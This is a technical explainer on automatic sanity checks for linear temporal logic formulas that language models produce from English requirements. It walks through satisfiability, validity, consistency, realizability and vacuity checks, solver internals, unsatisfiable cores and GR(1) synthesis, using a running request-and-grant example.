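# Sanity checks on temporal specifications written by language models

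## What is a temporal specification, and what does a sanity check ask of it?

A temporal specification is a formula that states precisely how a system must behave over time, including what must never happen, what must eventually happen, and in which order. Engineers write these formulas for network protocols, medical devices and aircraft software because verification tools can't check a design against a paragraph of English. Requirements nearly always start out in English, though, and few people who know a system well also know the logic, so researchers have begun to use large language models to translate the requirements into formulas. The translator is the model together with any code around it. A sanity check is an automatic test that a program runs on the resulting formula, or on a set of formulas, without consulting the original requirement. For example, it can detect that no behaviour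 could satisfy the formula.

### Traces and operators

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs. LTL formulas describe traces. A trace is an infinite sequence of steps, with a record at each step of which atomic propositions are true. An atomic proposition, or atom, is a basic statement, such as "a request is made", that is true or false at each step. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026), which presents a translator coupled to a logic library, formally defines a trace as an infinite sequence e₀, e₁, e₂, … of subsets of AP, the finite set of atoms. A program that halts also has an infinite trace if its last step is repeated forever.

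Formulas combine atoms using the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if-then) and temporal operators. Every formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a formula is true on a trace when it is true at step 0.

| Operator | True at step i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ (always) | φ is true at step i and at every later step | G ¬(red ∧ green): the light never shows red and green together |
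| F φ (now or later) | φ is true at some step j ≥ i | F ready: the system is ready now or will be at some later step |
| X φ (at the next step) | φ is true at step i + 1 | X idle: the system is idle one step from now |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at some step j ≥ i, and φ is true at every step from i up to, but not including, j | wait U done: the system waits until it is done, and it does get done |

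F includes the present step, since j may equal i. Prose explanations often leave this unclear. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) explain F as meaning that a reachable future state exists in which the condition is true, which doesn't make clear whether the present counts.

The until operator, U, is also easy to misread. The formula wait U done requires done to happen at some point. Weak until, W, also accepts a trace on which done never happens, as long as wait stays true forever. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misread LTL, collected answers that confuse the two operators and suggests that even experienced users may make this mistake. Other answers in the study apply the right condition at the wrong step.

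Operators can also be nested. G F grant is true when, from every step, a grant occurs at that step or later, so grants never stop for good.

### A request, a grant and two traces

The standard translation of the requirement "every request is eventually granted" is G(req → F grant), where req means there is a request at this step and grant means there is a grant at this step. The formula means that at every step, if there is a request, there is a grant at that step or later. This requirement is rarely enough on its own, because a system that issues grants at every step, even without requests, satisfies it. A ​second requirement, "nothing is granted without a request", rules out those unrequested grants with the formula G(grant → req).

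| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Every later step | G(req → F grant) | G(grant → req) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | req | req, grant | neither | true | true |
| Trace B | req | grant | neither | true | false |

On trace A, the grant at step 1 answers the requests at both step 0 and step 1. If F excluded the present step, trace A would violate the first formula, because no grant follows step 1. Trace B also satisfies the first formula, but it violates the companion because there is a grant at step 1 when the request no longer holds.

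Many people would disagree with that last verdict, because the grant in trace B did follow a request. The formula G(grant → req) requires the request to be present at the same step as the grant. This suits a hardware arbiter whose request line stays up until the answer arrives, but is a poor fit for a help desk. A looser reading of the same English sentence is that no grant comes before the first request. Its formula is ¬grant W req, which trace B satisfies. Replacing W with U would also require a request to occur eventually.

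The first requirement becomes just as ambiguous if its wording changes slightly. *LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolchain for translating requirements with small open-weight models, lists three readings of "every request is followed by a grant": a grant at the same step, at the next step, or at some strictly later step. In LTL these are G(req → grant), G(req → X grant) and G(req → X F grant). No two are true on exactly the same traces, and G(req → F grant) is weaker than all three.

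### From sentence to formula

The first step of a translation is choosing the atoms. They should expose as much logical structure as the language allows, so "Mary will not join the team and will not play the flute" should yield two atoms, each negated. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose models on this step in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. The newest was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which later models have overtaken. Several models made the whole sentence a single atom. With a minimal prompt, the models' F1-scores, which combine the share of the right atoms a model finds with the share of its atoms that are right, ranged from 25% to 79%. With a detailed prompt, every model scored above 77%.

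Atoms also matter because a solver treats them as arbitrary symbols, so a formula that uses the atom "granted" is unrelated to one that uses "grant", even if a human reader sees a connection. Danso and colleagues point out that testing whether two formulas agree is meaningless when they use different atoms, and that a property can be useless for analysis if its atoms are coarser than those of the system model. Researchers usually avoid these problems by supplying the atoms. Quansah and Bonnah attach a definition of each atom to every requirement, such as p for "lane departure detected" and q for "obstacle detection active", and the language model translates using that list.

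Some translators then write the formula directly in LTL. Quansah and Bonnah's model instead writes a restricted English whose structure mirrors LTL, in which the running example becomes "always, if req, then eventually, grant". A fixed program converts this into symbols, so any error of meaning must come from the model. Andresel and colleagues retrieve similar worked examples from a stored collection, add them to the prompt, and block any next token that the grammar of LTL forbids.

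A parser, rather than a language model, should then accept or reject the result. When Danso and colleagues asked models to judge whether formulas were well formed, with the full grammar in the prompt, accuracy ranged from 53% to 78%. They concluded that any practical tool must wrap the model in a verified parser. If parsing fails, Andresel and colleagues send the parser's message back to the model for another attempt.

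Formulas that parse then undergo sanity checks. Quansah and Bonnah test each formula individually with Spot, a library for LTL, while Andresel and colleagues test whole sets of formulas with a solver named BLACK.

A formula that passes the sanity checks goes to a model checker or a synthesizer. A model checker takes the formula and a model of the system and searches for a trace of the system that violates the formula. If there is one, the engineer gets it as a counterexample. A synthesizer takes only the formula and tries to construct a system that satisfies it. An error in the formula is more serious with a synthesizer, because there is no independent design that could conflict with the formula and reveal the error.

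A benchmark also has a reference formula, which is the translation that an expert or dataset gives as correct. The usual test is whether the model's formula is semantically equivalent to the reference, meaning that both are true on exactly the same traces. Newcomb and Ochoa wrote reference formulas for their 15 test requirements but used them only as guides, since a loosely worded sentence often has several defensible translations. In practical use there is no reference formula, because an engineer who had one wouldn't need a translation.

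### Five questions about a formula

The checks differ in the question that each one puts and in what it needs besides the formula.

| Check | Question | Further input |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Is the formula true on at least one trace? | None |
| Validity | Is the formula true on every trace, so that it demands nothing? | None |
| Consistency | Does some single trace satisfy all the formulas together? | The other formulas in the set |
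| Realizability | Could some system satisfy the formula whatever its environment does? | A division of the atoms into those the system controls and those the environment controls |
| Vacuity | Is the formula true of a system for a reason that makes part of it irrelevant, for instance because its condition never occurs? | A model of the system |

A formula is non-trivial if it is satisfiable but not valid. In the running example, G(req → F grant) is satisfiable because trace A satisfies it, and it is not valid because a trace with a request that is never followed by a grant violates it. Trace A satisfies both formulas, so they are consistent. A trace with no requests and no grants also satisfies both, and a vacuity check looks for this kind of easy success.

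A formula is inherently vacuous if part of it could be replaced without changing the formula's meaning, whatever the system. Rozier and Vardi note that engineers can test for this before any model of the system exists. They also note that the test misses many possible errors, and they call realizability a stronger check.

The third column of the table has no entry for the requirement, so if G(req → F grant) were a botched translation of "no request is ever granted", all five checks would return the same verdicts. A failed check can still be strong evidence of an error. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* argues that a valid or unsatisfiable property is certainly the result of an error. A pass is much weaker evidence that a translation is correct, and Quansah and Bonnah write that their own filter can establish only that a translation is "not obviously wrong".

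Sanity checks are older than language models, and their designers had human mistakes in mind. When a model checker finds a violation, it returns a counterexample, but when it finds none, it usually reports only that the specification holds. *Sanity Checks in Formal Verification* describes a growing awareness that this positive result should also be questioned, since the model or the specification may itself contain a mistake, and it describes sanity checks as further automatic reasoning to find such mistakes. The need for these checks is greater when the specification is written before any design exists. For that setting, *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* lists satisfiability, non-validity and realizability as the basis of most existing checks.

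### ARSENAL and the rule-based years

Automatic translation has been combined with such checks since at least ARSENAL, which Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014) built at the research institute SRI International with a partner from the chip firm TTTech. Newcomb and Ochoa describe it as an early end-to-end framework. It contained no language model. A preprocessor joined multi-word terms into single tokens, a standard parser identified the grammatical dependencies between words, and hand-written rules turned those dependencies into logical relations and then into LTL. One test document, about an isolette (an incubator for infants), required the regulator to signal an interface failure whenever the lower desired temperature had an invalid status. ARSENAL translated this requirement into a formula of the form G(status invalid → failure true). It put G in front of every requirement unless a word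 such as "initialize" suggested otherwise.

ARSENAL then tested whether the formulas were satisfiable together and, at a later stage, whether they were realizable. Ghosh and colleagues note that a conflict may come from a mistake in the English or from an inaccuracy that the pipeline introduced. In the isolette case, the realizability check failed because of a fault in the requirements. They sent the temperature regulator from its initial state to normal operation under one condition and to a failed state under another, but both conditions could be true at once. ARSENAL proposed adding an assumption that the two never coincide. Rewording the sentences to make the conditions mutually exclusive made the specification realizable.

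The translation itself was fragile. In one test, the team reworded sentences and counted how often the output formula was still correct. Changing "and" to "or" left 87% of the formulas correct for one set of documents and 92% for the isolette. Changing "if A then B" to "B if A", which means the same thing, left only 65% correct across 40 isolette sentences. The team had tuned its rules partly on the isolette requirements, so this figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. The paper gives no score for the same sentences in their original order, so it is also hard to tell how many of the errors the rewording caused. On 188 sentences from other documents, not used for tuning, ARSENAL's formulas scored 0.63 on the F-measure, which measures how much their parts overlap with those of the expected formulas.

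ARSENAL dropped the negation from "A Radio Infill Unit shall never initiate a communication session" because its rules treated "never" as an expression of time. The resulting formula requires the unit to initiate sessions. It is satisfiable and is not a tautology, so neither test would flag the formula by itself. The error could have been exposed only if the formula conflicted with another requirement.

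Other rule-based tools avoided free English. FRET, for example, accepts requirements only in a restricted language called FRETish, translates them into a timed logic related to LTL, and passes the result to realizability and model-checking software. Engineers must learn the restricted language and its hidden assumptions, and Newcomb and Ochoa give this as a reason to try language models, which accept sentences as people write them.

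Language models have since replaced the rules, though their accuracy still varies widely between benchmarks. The checks have changed little, and the warning that came with them still applies. Twelve years after ARSENAL, Andresel and colleagues write that a conflict found by their consistency checker may mean that the requirements contradict each other or that one of them was translated incorrectly.

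## How do solvers find contradictions, tautologies and conflicts between formulas?

Solvers find contradictions, tautologies and conflicts between formulas by checking whether a given formula is true on at least one trace. To do this, a solver uses a finite machine that accepts exactly the traces on which the formula is true, and determines whether the machine accepts any trace. It can't test traces one by one, because there are infinitely many and each is infinitely long.

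### Turning a formula into an automaton

The machine is a Büchi automaton. It has a finite number of states, including one initial state and some marked as accepting. It reads a trace one step at a time and moves between states depending on which atoms are true at that step. An ordinary finite-state machine accepts a word if it ends in an accepting state, but a trace has no end. A Büchi automaton therefore accepts a trace if some way of reading it visits an accepting state infinitely often.

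The automaton for G(req → F grant) needs only two states, Clear and Pending. It is in Clear when no request is waiting and in Pending when at least one is. It starts in Clear, which is also its only accepting state.

| Current state | What is true at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | no request, or a grant | Clear |
| Clear | a request and no grant | Pending |
| Pending | a grant | Clear |
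| Pending | no grant | Pending |

Trace A from the previous section has requests at steps 0 and 1 and a grant at step 1. On this trace, the automaton moves to Pending, returns to Clear and stays there forever, so it accepts the trace. On a trace with one request and no grant, the automaton enters Pending and never leaves, so it rejects the trace.

Translation programs build such automata by splitting each temporal operator into a requirement on the present step and a requirement on the next. For example, F grant is true now if grant is true now or if F grant is true at the next step. Each state records the requirements carried forward, and Pending is the state that carries F grant. The acceptance condition rules out runs that carry F grant forward forever.

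The number of states in the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. *LTL Satisfiability Checking*, by Kristin Rozier and Moshe Vardi, gives the simple example of F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, which requires each of n events to happen at some point. Its automaton has to distinguish every combination of events that may already have happened, so the smallest one has 2ⁿ states, or 1,024 for ten events.

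### Searching for a cycle

Since the automaton has finitely many states, every infinite run visits some state infinitely often. The formula is therefore satisfiable exactly when the initial state can reach an accepting state that lies on a cycle. The solver explores the automaton from the initial state and, for each accepting state it reaches, looks for a path back to that state. If it finds one, the path to the state and the cycle together give a witness trace, with a finite opening followed by a block of steps that repeats forever. If no reachable accepting state has a path back to itself, the formula is unsatisfiable.

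For G(req → F grant), the search can end immediately because the initial state, Clear, is also accepting and has a self-loop that the automaton can follow when there is no request. The resulting witness proves the formula satisfiable but contains neither a request nor a grant. An engineer who wants a witness that exercises the formula can test G(req → F grant) ∧ F req instead, which forces the solver to include a request.

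### Negations and conjunctions

Solvers use the same search to check whether a formula is valid, meaning true on every trace. A formula is valid exactly when no trace satisfies its negation, so the solver negates the formula and tests the result for satisfiability. For example, the negation of G(req → F grant) is F(req ∧ G ¬grant), which is true when a request occurs at some step and no grant occurs at that step or later. Many traces satisfy this negation, so the original formula is not valid.

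Suppose a translator had used the same atom twice and written G(req → F req). The negation is F(req ∧ G ¬req), which requires req to be both true and false at some step, because G includes the present. No trace satisfies the negation, so the formula is a tautology. Rozier and Vardi use the general form of this mistake, G(b₁ → F b₂) with b₁ and b₂ equivalent, to argue for a separate validity test. A model checker would report that any system satisfies such a formula, and the vacuity checks of the time did not catch it.

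A set of formulas is consistent if their conjunction is satisfiable. *LTL Satisfiability Checking* recommends that verification tools test each formula and its negation, and points out that formulas that pass individually may still be unsatisfiable together. Testing the conjunction as well makes 2n + 1 satisfiability tests for n formulas. A solver can also check whether φ implies ψ by testing whether φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. Rozier and Vardi add in *A Multi-Encoding Approach for LTL Symbolic Satisfiability Checking* that engineers have to repeat the tests whenever they add or refine a requirement, so the tests need to be fast even on large sets.

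### A conflict that needs three formulas

Andresel and colleagues tested their consistency checker on three requirements: "every request must be granted", "requests will not be granted" and "some request will be made". The corresponding formulas are G(req → F grant), G ¬grant and F req. Each formula is satisfiable, and so is every pair.

| Formulas | Satisfiable? | A witness |
|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant), G ¬grant | Yes | Nothing ever happens |
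| G(req → F grant), F req | Yes | A request at step 0, a grant at step 1, then nothing |
| G ¬grant, F req | Yes | A request at step 0, then nothing |
| All three | No | None |

The automaton for the whole set shows why. G ¬grant removes every transition in the first table that requires a grant. F req adds a second component with two states, Waiting (no request so far) and the accepting state Seen. The combined automaton tracks both components and accepts a trace only if the run visits both Clear and Seen infinitely often.

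The run begins in Clear and Waiting. If no request ever arrives, it stays there and Seen never occurs. If a request arrives, the run moves to Pending and Seen. Only a grant leads out of Pending, and grants are now impossible, so Clear never occurs again. Neither of the automaton's two cycles satisfies both conditions, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable".

A tool that compares formulas two at a time would miss this conflict, and it can also miss conflicts that involve more formulas. For example, a specification might require that every request leads to an approval, every approval leads to a payment, no payment is ever made, and some request occurs. Any three of these requirements are consistent, but all four together are not. Only a test of the full conjunction covers all these cases.

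Most people would say that "every request must be granted" and "requests will not be granted" contradict each other, but logically both are true if nobody ever makes a request. A checker given only those two requirements would pass them, even though together they imply that there are no requests. The example's third requirement rules out that case, which makes the specification inconsistent. Authors often leave such a requirement out because it seems too obvious to write down, so it is worth adding F req (a request eventually occurs), or its equivalent for each triggering condition, before running the check.

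### What the test costs, and how tools cope

Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that the difficulty of testing LTL formulas for satisfiability varies with the temporal operators allowed in them. With some sets of operators the problem is NP-complete, and with others it is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) opens with this result. For LTL with all its operators, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. No known algorithm solves every such problem quickly. Restricting the propositional connectives can lower the complexity.

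Tools have several ways to avoid these worst cases in practice. Spot, the library that Quansah and Bonnah use, constructs the automaton state by state. It labels each edge with a Boolean formula, much as the first table does, so a single edge can cover many combinations of atoms. When this approach is used to check satisfiability, constructing the automaton takes the most computation.

The model checker NuSMV can test satisfiability without listing states. Users give it a universal model, which can produce every possible trace, and ask whether the model satisfies ¬φ. If φ is satisfiable, some trace violates ¬φ, and NuSMV returns that trace as a counterexample, which is a witness for φ. NuSMV describes the automaton by constraints on Boolean variables. For the formula F grant, for example, it adds one variable that is true exactly when F grant will be true at the next step. A fairness condition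 requires that, infinitely often, either F grant is false or grant is true, so F grant can't stay true forever without a grant. NuSMV stores these constraints in binary decision diagrams, which are compact representations of Boolean functions, and can handle far more states than a program that lists them.

*LTL Satisfiability Checking* reports a 2006 comparison of explicit and symbolic tools by Rozier and Vardi, with a limit of four hours per formula. No explicit tool got beyond ten events on formulas of the form F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ. The symbolic tools NuSMV and CadenceSMV solved random formulas more than 200 symbols long in a few seconds. Rozier and Vardi found no wrong answers from any symbolic tool in many thousands of formulas, but every explicit tool gave at least one, including Spot, the only explicit tool they considered to be of industrial quality. They tested Spot 0.3, so the result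 is weak evidence about current versions such as 2.15.1, released in April 2026.

They also found that no single symbolic encoding was best across their later benchmarks, so their tool PANDA runs several in parallel and stops when one finishes. A translated requirement is usually much shorter than these benchmark formulas. Solving time therefore matters mainly when an engineer tests the conjunction of all the requirements in a long document.

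Researchers found in 2006 that most random formulas were satisfiable at every length they tried. This matters for translation because a formula assembled without any requirement in mind will usually pass a satisfiability check.

BLACK, the solver in Andresel and colleagues' toolchain, takes a third approach. Geatti, Gigante and Montanari, in *BLACK*, explain that it works on a tableau, a tree in which each branch is an attempt to build a satisfying trace step by step. BLACK encodes the tree down to a depth k as a propositional formula and passes that to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula without temporal operators can be true. At each depth it asks up to three questions:

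1. Has every branch run into a direct contradiction? If so, the formula is unsatisfiable.
2. Does some branch already give a complete satisfying trace? If so, the formula is satisfiable.
3. Does any branch remain after BLACK discards those that keep postponing a demand they can never meet? If not, the formula is unsatisfiable.

If none of these decides whether the formula is satisfiable, BLACK increases k and repeats. The third question resolves the request example. A branch can postpone F req, or F grant after a request, indefinitely without a contradiction, so the first question would never end the search. Geatti and colleagues state a theorem that the procedure always terminates with the correct answer.

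When BLACK finds a formula satisfiable, it can print a witness trace and check that the formula is true on it, using a simple evaluator independent of the solver. BLACK's test suite does this for more than 3,300 formulas. An "unsatisfiable" verdict comes with no trace to check, so an engineer who doubts it needs a different kind of evidence.

### Unsatisfiable cores

When formulas conflict, a solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the formulas that is itself inconsistent. In a document with 80 requirements, a core of three is short enough to check by hand. A core is minimal if removing any one of its formulas makes the rest satisfiable. Solvers don't always return minimal cores, and Andresel and colleagues allow for this by defining a core as "a minimal (or smaller) subset" that is inconsistent.

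One simple way to find a minimal core is deletion. The program removes one formula and tests the rest. If the rest is still unsatisfiable, the formula wasn't needed for the conflict, so the program discards it. Otherwise, the program puts it back. After one pass through the set, the remaining formulas form a minimal core. With n formulas, this takes n further satisfiability tests.

A set can have several cores, and the order of deletion determines which one the program finds. Take the set G(req → F grant), G ¬grant, G ¬req and F req. If the program first tries to delete G(req → F grant), the rest still conflicts, and it ends with the core G ¬req and F req. If it first tries to delete G ¬req, it ends with the other three formulas, which form the conflict shown in the table above. An engineer who resolves one conflict should therefore run the check again.

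### Does a conflict expose a translation error?

Andresel and colleagues claim that satisfiability checking helps detect translation errors as well as conflicts in the requirements. As evidence, they reworded the second requirement, "requests will not be granted", in five ways and translated it again together with the other two. "Requests are not granted" gave the right formula. "No request shall be granted" and "requests shall not be granted" became G ¬req, which forbids requests instead of grants. BLACK found the set unsatisfiable, and they count this as detecting a translation error.

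But a correct translation would also have been unsatisfiable, because the three requirements conflict in English. The verdict therefore doesn't reveal the mistake. Checking smaller sets of the requirements with both translations shows when the verdicts would differ.

| Requirements in the set | With the correct G ¬grant | With the mistaken G ¬req |
|---|---|---|
| Every request must be granted; no request shall be granted; some request will be made | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
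| No request shall be granted; some request will be made | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable |
| Every request must be granted; no request shall be granted | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

The translator alone causes the alarm only in the middle row. The claim is right in principle, because a mistranslated formula can conflict with a correct one, but the experiment used the top row. In the bottom row, the same mistake goes undetected.

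The core reveals the mistake in their experiment. With correct translations, the minimal core contains all three formulas. With the mistaken translation, it contains only G ¬req and F req, which translate "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made". These two English sentences are compatible, so a reader who compares them with the core can see that at least one of the formulas is wrong. A person or another tool has to make this comparison, because the solver doesn't read the requirements.

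The remaining two rewordings, "requests are never granted" and "requests will never be granted", produced a different error. When the prompt did not include the LTL grammar, the model translated all three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". The combined formula is a tautology, because F req is true if a request ever occurs and G(req → F grant) is true if none does. The consistency check that Andresel and colleagues describe tests only satisfiability, so it would miss both this error and the conflict between the requirements. A validity test on the combined formula would have caught the error. The full toolchain, which includes the grammar in the prompt, joined the formulas correctly. It would be safer to have ordinary code join them, so that the model can't choose the wrong connective.

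Counting the original wording, that variant got the whole set right for two of six wordings. The satisfiability test would flag those two and the two with G ¬req, and it would pass the two joined by "or". All six are versions of one deliberately contradictory set. Andresel and colleagues describe a benchmark that also contains consistent sets but report no results for them, so the experiment can't show how often a translation error makes consistent requirements look inconsistent.

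A perfect translation preserves any fault in the requirements themselves, like the one in ARSENAL's isolette document, so the number of alarms is a poor measure of a translator's quality. These faults also cause problems for automatic repair. Andresel and colleagues feed the core back to the model for another attempt, but if the original sentences conflict, the model can only remove the conflict by mistranslating one of them.

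### Getting the test itself wrong

Validity and satisfiability are easy to confuse when describing a check. *CoT-TL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) translates instructions for robots and drones into temporal logic by giving a language model six worked examples, and it passes each output to Spot before accepting it. The method section defines a valid output as a formula whose negation is unsatisfiable, which is the definition of a tautology. Taken literally, this rule would reject the paper's own example, F(purple_room ∧ F red_room), which sends a drone to the purple room and then to the red room, because a drone that never takes off satisfies the negation.

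The paper's results show that the program can't be applying this rule. With GPT-4, it matched the reference formula for about 80% to 92% of instructions on three datasets, and formulas that tell a robot where to go or what to pick up aren't tautologies. The paper's introduction gives a different condition, that the formula must parse and be satisfiable. The pseudocode instead accepts any formula for which Spot returns no error, retries up to five times if there is one, and takes a majority vote over three accepted outputs. This condition may be even weaker, because Spot doesn't treat an unsatisfiable formula as an error. Spot translates it into an automaton that accepts no trace, and a program has to check separately whether the automaton is empty, which the pseudocode doesn't do.

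Specialists make similar mistakes. Rozier and Vardi write that G(b₁ → F b₂) is unsatisfiable if b₂ is a contradiction. But the formula then reduces to G ¬b₁, which is true on any trace where b₁ never holds. It is therefore unsatisfiable only if b₁ is a tautology. A check taken from a paper is worth testing first on one contradiction, one tautology and one ordinary formula, to confirm that it accepts only the last.

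In tests by Manas and colleagues, the Spot step made little difference to accuracy. Removing it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 79.6% to 75.5% on drone instructions, from 91.7% to 87.0% on a household robot dataset, and from 90.0% to 89.5% on pick-and-place tasks. The researchers explain that most wrong translations had misplaced brackets or the wrong atoms, which did not cause errors in Spot. In one case the correct formula was F C ∧ G ¬Y, meaning the robot eventually reaches C and never enters Y. The model wrote F(C ∧ G ¬Y), which allows the robot to enter Y before it reaches C. Both formulas are satisfiable and neither is a tautology, so the printed rule would reject both and the other two versions would accept both.

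## What does it add to ask whether any system could meet the specification?

A satisfiability solver looks for one acceptable trace, and it may choose everything on that trace, including when requests arrive. A real system cannot control when its users send requests. A realizability check accounts for this, so it requires specifying which atoms the environment sets (the inputs) and which the system sets (the outputs). In the running example, req is an input and grant is an output.

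### A game between the system and its environment

Realizability is defined by a game between the environment and the system. At each step, the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs. Their choices make up a trace, and the system wins if the formula is true on it. A strategy for the system is a function that takes the inputs up to and including the current step and returns that step's outputs. The formula is realizable if some strategy wins for every infinite sequence of inputs.

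| Formulas | Satisfiable? | Realizable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(req → F grant) | Yes | Yes | The system can grant at every step |
| G(req ∧ F grant) | Yes | No | The environment can send no request at step 0 |
| G(req ↔ X grant) | Yes | Yes | The system can copy each request one step later |
| G(grant ↔ X req) | Yes | No | The environment can see the grant and then do the opposite |
| G(req → X F grant) and G(grant → req) | Yes | No | The environment can send one request at step 0 and then stop |

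The second formula uses "and" where the requirement needs "if-then", which is a common mistake. It requires a request at every step, but requests are an input that the system doesn't control. The formula still passes a satisfiability check, because a trace with a request and a grant at every step satisfies it.

The fourth formula has the X on the wrong side. It requires a grant now exactly when a request will arrive at the next step. For every sequence of requests, some sequence of grants satisfies the formula: the same sequence shifted one step earlier. But no strategy can produce those grants, because each one depends on the next step's input, which the system does not have yet.

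In the last row, each formula is realizable alone and the two are consistent. The first requires a grant strictly after each request, while the second allows grants only during a request, so the system can't obey both if the only request comes at step 0. Each formula is a defensible reading of its sentence, but reading the second sentence as "no grant before the first request", ¬grant W req, makes the pair realizable.

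Every valid formula is realizable, and every realizable formula is satisfiable. Where realizability falls between validity and satisfiability depends on how the atoms are divided into inputs and outputs. If all the atoms are outputs, realizability is the same as satisfiability, and if all are inputs, it is the same as validity. Dividing them wrongly can therefore hide an error or create a false alarm. For example, marking req as an output makes the faulty formula G(req ∧ F grant) realizable, and marking grant as an input makes the correct formula G(req → F grant) unrealizable.

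### Who moves first

The order of moves within a step can also change the verdict, as the requirements G(req → F grant) and G(grant → req) show on the automaton from the previous section. The system must return to the state Clear infinitely often and never grant without a request.

If the play is in Pending and the environment sends no more requests, a grant would violate the second formula, so the play stays in Pending forever and the system loses. The system therefore has to avoid Pending. If it receives the request before it answers in the same step, it can grant exactly when there is a request and the play never leaves Clear, so the pair is realizable.

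Now suppose the system must choose its output first. If it grants, the environment can withhold the request, which violates the second formula. If it doesn't grant, the environment can send a request and move the play to Pending. The system loses from both states, so the pair is unrealizable.

Hardware designers call a system a Mealy machine if its outputs can depend on the current input, and a Moore machine if they depend only on earlier inputs. A requirements document seldom specifies which kind is needed, so someone has to state whether the input or the output comes first in each step, along with the formulas.

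### What the game costs to solve

A Büchi automaton may have several runs on the same trace. This isn't a problem when a solver is looking for a single trace, but in a game the right run may depend on moves that the environment hasn't made yet. The solver therefore needs a deterministic automaton, in which each state has exactly one next state for each setting of the atoms. Building the Büchi automaton can take exponential space, and making it deterministic can add a second exponential.

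Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that deciding whether any system can meet a specification is 2EXPTIME-complete for full LTL, so doubly exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. In practice, *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a study of language models as circuit designers, reports that the winning tool from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition solved 1,297 of the competition's 1,586 specifications, with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each.

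Many tools avoid the double exponential by accepting only a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

(I₁ ∧ G S₁ ∧ GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (I₂ ∧ G S₂ ∧ GF B₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Bₖ)

The left side contains assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains guarantees by the system. On each side, I is a condition on the start, S is a rule for each step, and the GF formulas are conditions that must hold infinitely often. The requirement G(grant → req) is already a step rule. G(req → F grant) is not in a permitted form, but we can rewrite it as step rules and the recurring condition GF Clear by adding a helper variable that records whether the play is in Clear or Pending.

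A solver finds the winning states with three nested loops over the game graph. According to *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026), this takes time O(n³mk) on a graph with n states, where m and k are the numbers of recurring conditions on each side. But the graph can be exponential in the number of variables, so tools often handle whole sets of states at once. The basic operation computes the states from which the system can force the play into a given set. GR(1) needs only a quadratic number of these operations, according to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025).

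### The counterstrategy

When the system has no winning strategy, the environment has one, called a counterstrategy, which a solver can return as a finite machine. A counterexample from a model checker is a single trace, but a counterstrategy may need to react to what the system does. For the request and grant pair with the system moving first, the environment wins by sending a request exactly when there is no grant. Any grant then violates G(grant → req), and a system that never grants violates G(req → F grant).

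An engineer can read the counterstrategy and judge whether the real environment could behave that way. If it could, the requirement is too strong or the translation is wrong. Otherwise, the specification is missing an assumption.

*Natural Synthesis* instructs a language model to write either a circuit that meets the specification or an environment in which every circuit violates it, and a model checker then verifies the answer. On the first attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of the competition's specifications, 640 realizable and 752 unrealizable. After two rounds of feedback from the model checker, it had solved 1,467, more than the winning tool.

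### Correct translations that fail

An unrealizable specification may still be a correct translation, because people leave out assumptions they take for granted when they write requirements. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a bus between two devices. Each device's requests must eventually lead to a grant, only one device may have the bus at a time, and the arbiter must not grant while a third party has locked the bus. Each formula matches its English sentence, but the specification is unrealizable because the environment can lock the bus at step 0, never unlock it, and send a request.

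The assumption G a, that the bus is always unlocked, makes the specification realizable but contradicts the description, in which the third party can lock the bus. The much weaker assumption GF a, that the bus is always unlocked again at some later step, also works. Georgescu and colleagues warn that engineers may choose assumptions to make a specification realizable rather than to describe the environment accurately. Once the environment violates an assumption, the system no longer has to meet its guarantees.

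Ghosh and colleagues' ARSENAL, the rule-based translator described earlier, used counterstrategies to suggest such assumptions until the formulas became realizable or the user had rejected every suggestion. A solver can show that a proposed assumption is sufficient, but only someone who knows the environment can tell whether it is true.

They also found a missing assumption in the documentation of TTEthernet, a network protocol. One requirement was that a device in the flood state must eventually leave it, which ARSENAL translated into G(flood → F ¬flood). A model checker found a counterexample in which the environment kept sending a start-up frame that reset the device's timer. The formula matched the requirement, but the document omitted the assumption that other devices wouldn't send these frames indefinitely. Model checking found this problem, but a missing assumption can also make a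 realizability check fail.

### Systems that win by breaking an assumption

Assumptions can also make a wrong formula pass the realizability check. Suppose a translator writes two plausible-sounding assumptions about the users of the running example: G(grant → X ¬req), meaning that the request line drops after a grant, and GF req, meaning that requests never stop for good. If the system grants at every step, the first assumption forces req to be false from step 1 onwards, which violates the second. The implication from assumptions to guarantees is then true whatever the guarantees are. Even G(req ∧ F grant), which is unrealizable alone, becomes realizable.

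Some GR(1) tools limit this with strict semantics, under which the system must obey its start condition and step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. G(req ∧ F grant) would then be unrealizable again, because it requires a request at every step, which is a step rule. But a system can still avoid its recurring guarantees, such as GF grant, by making a recurring assumption fail.

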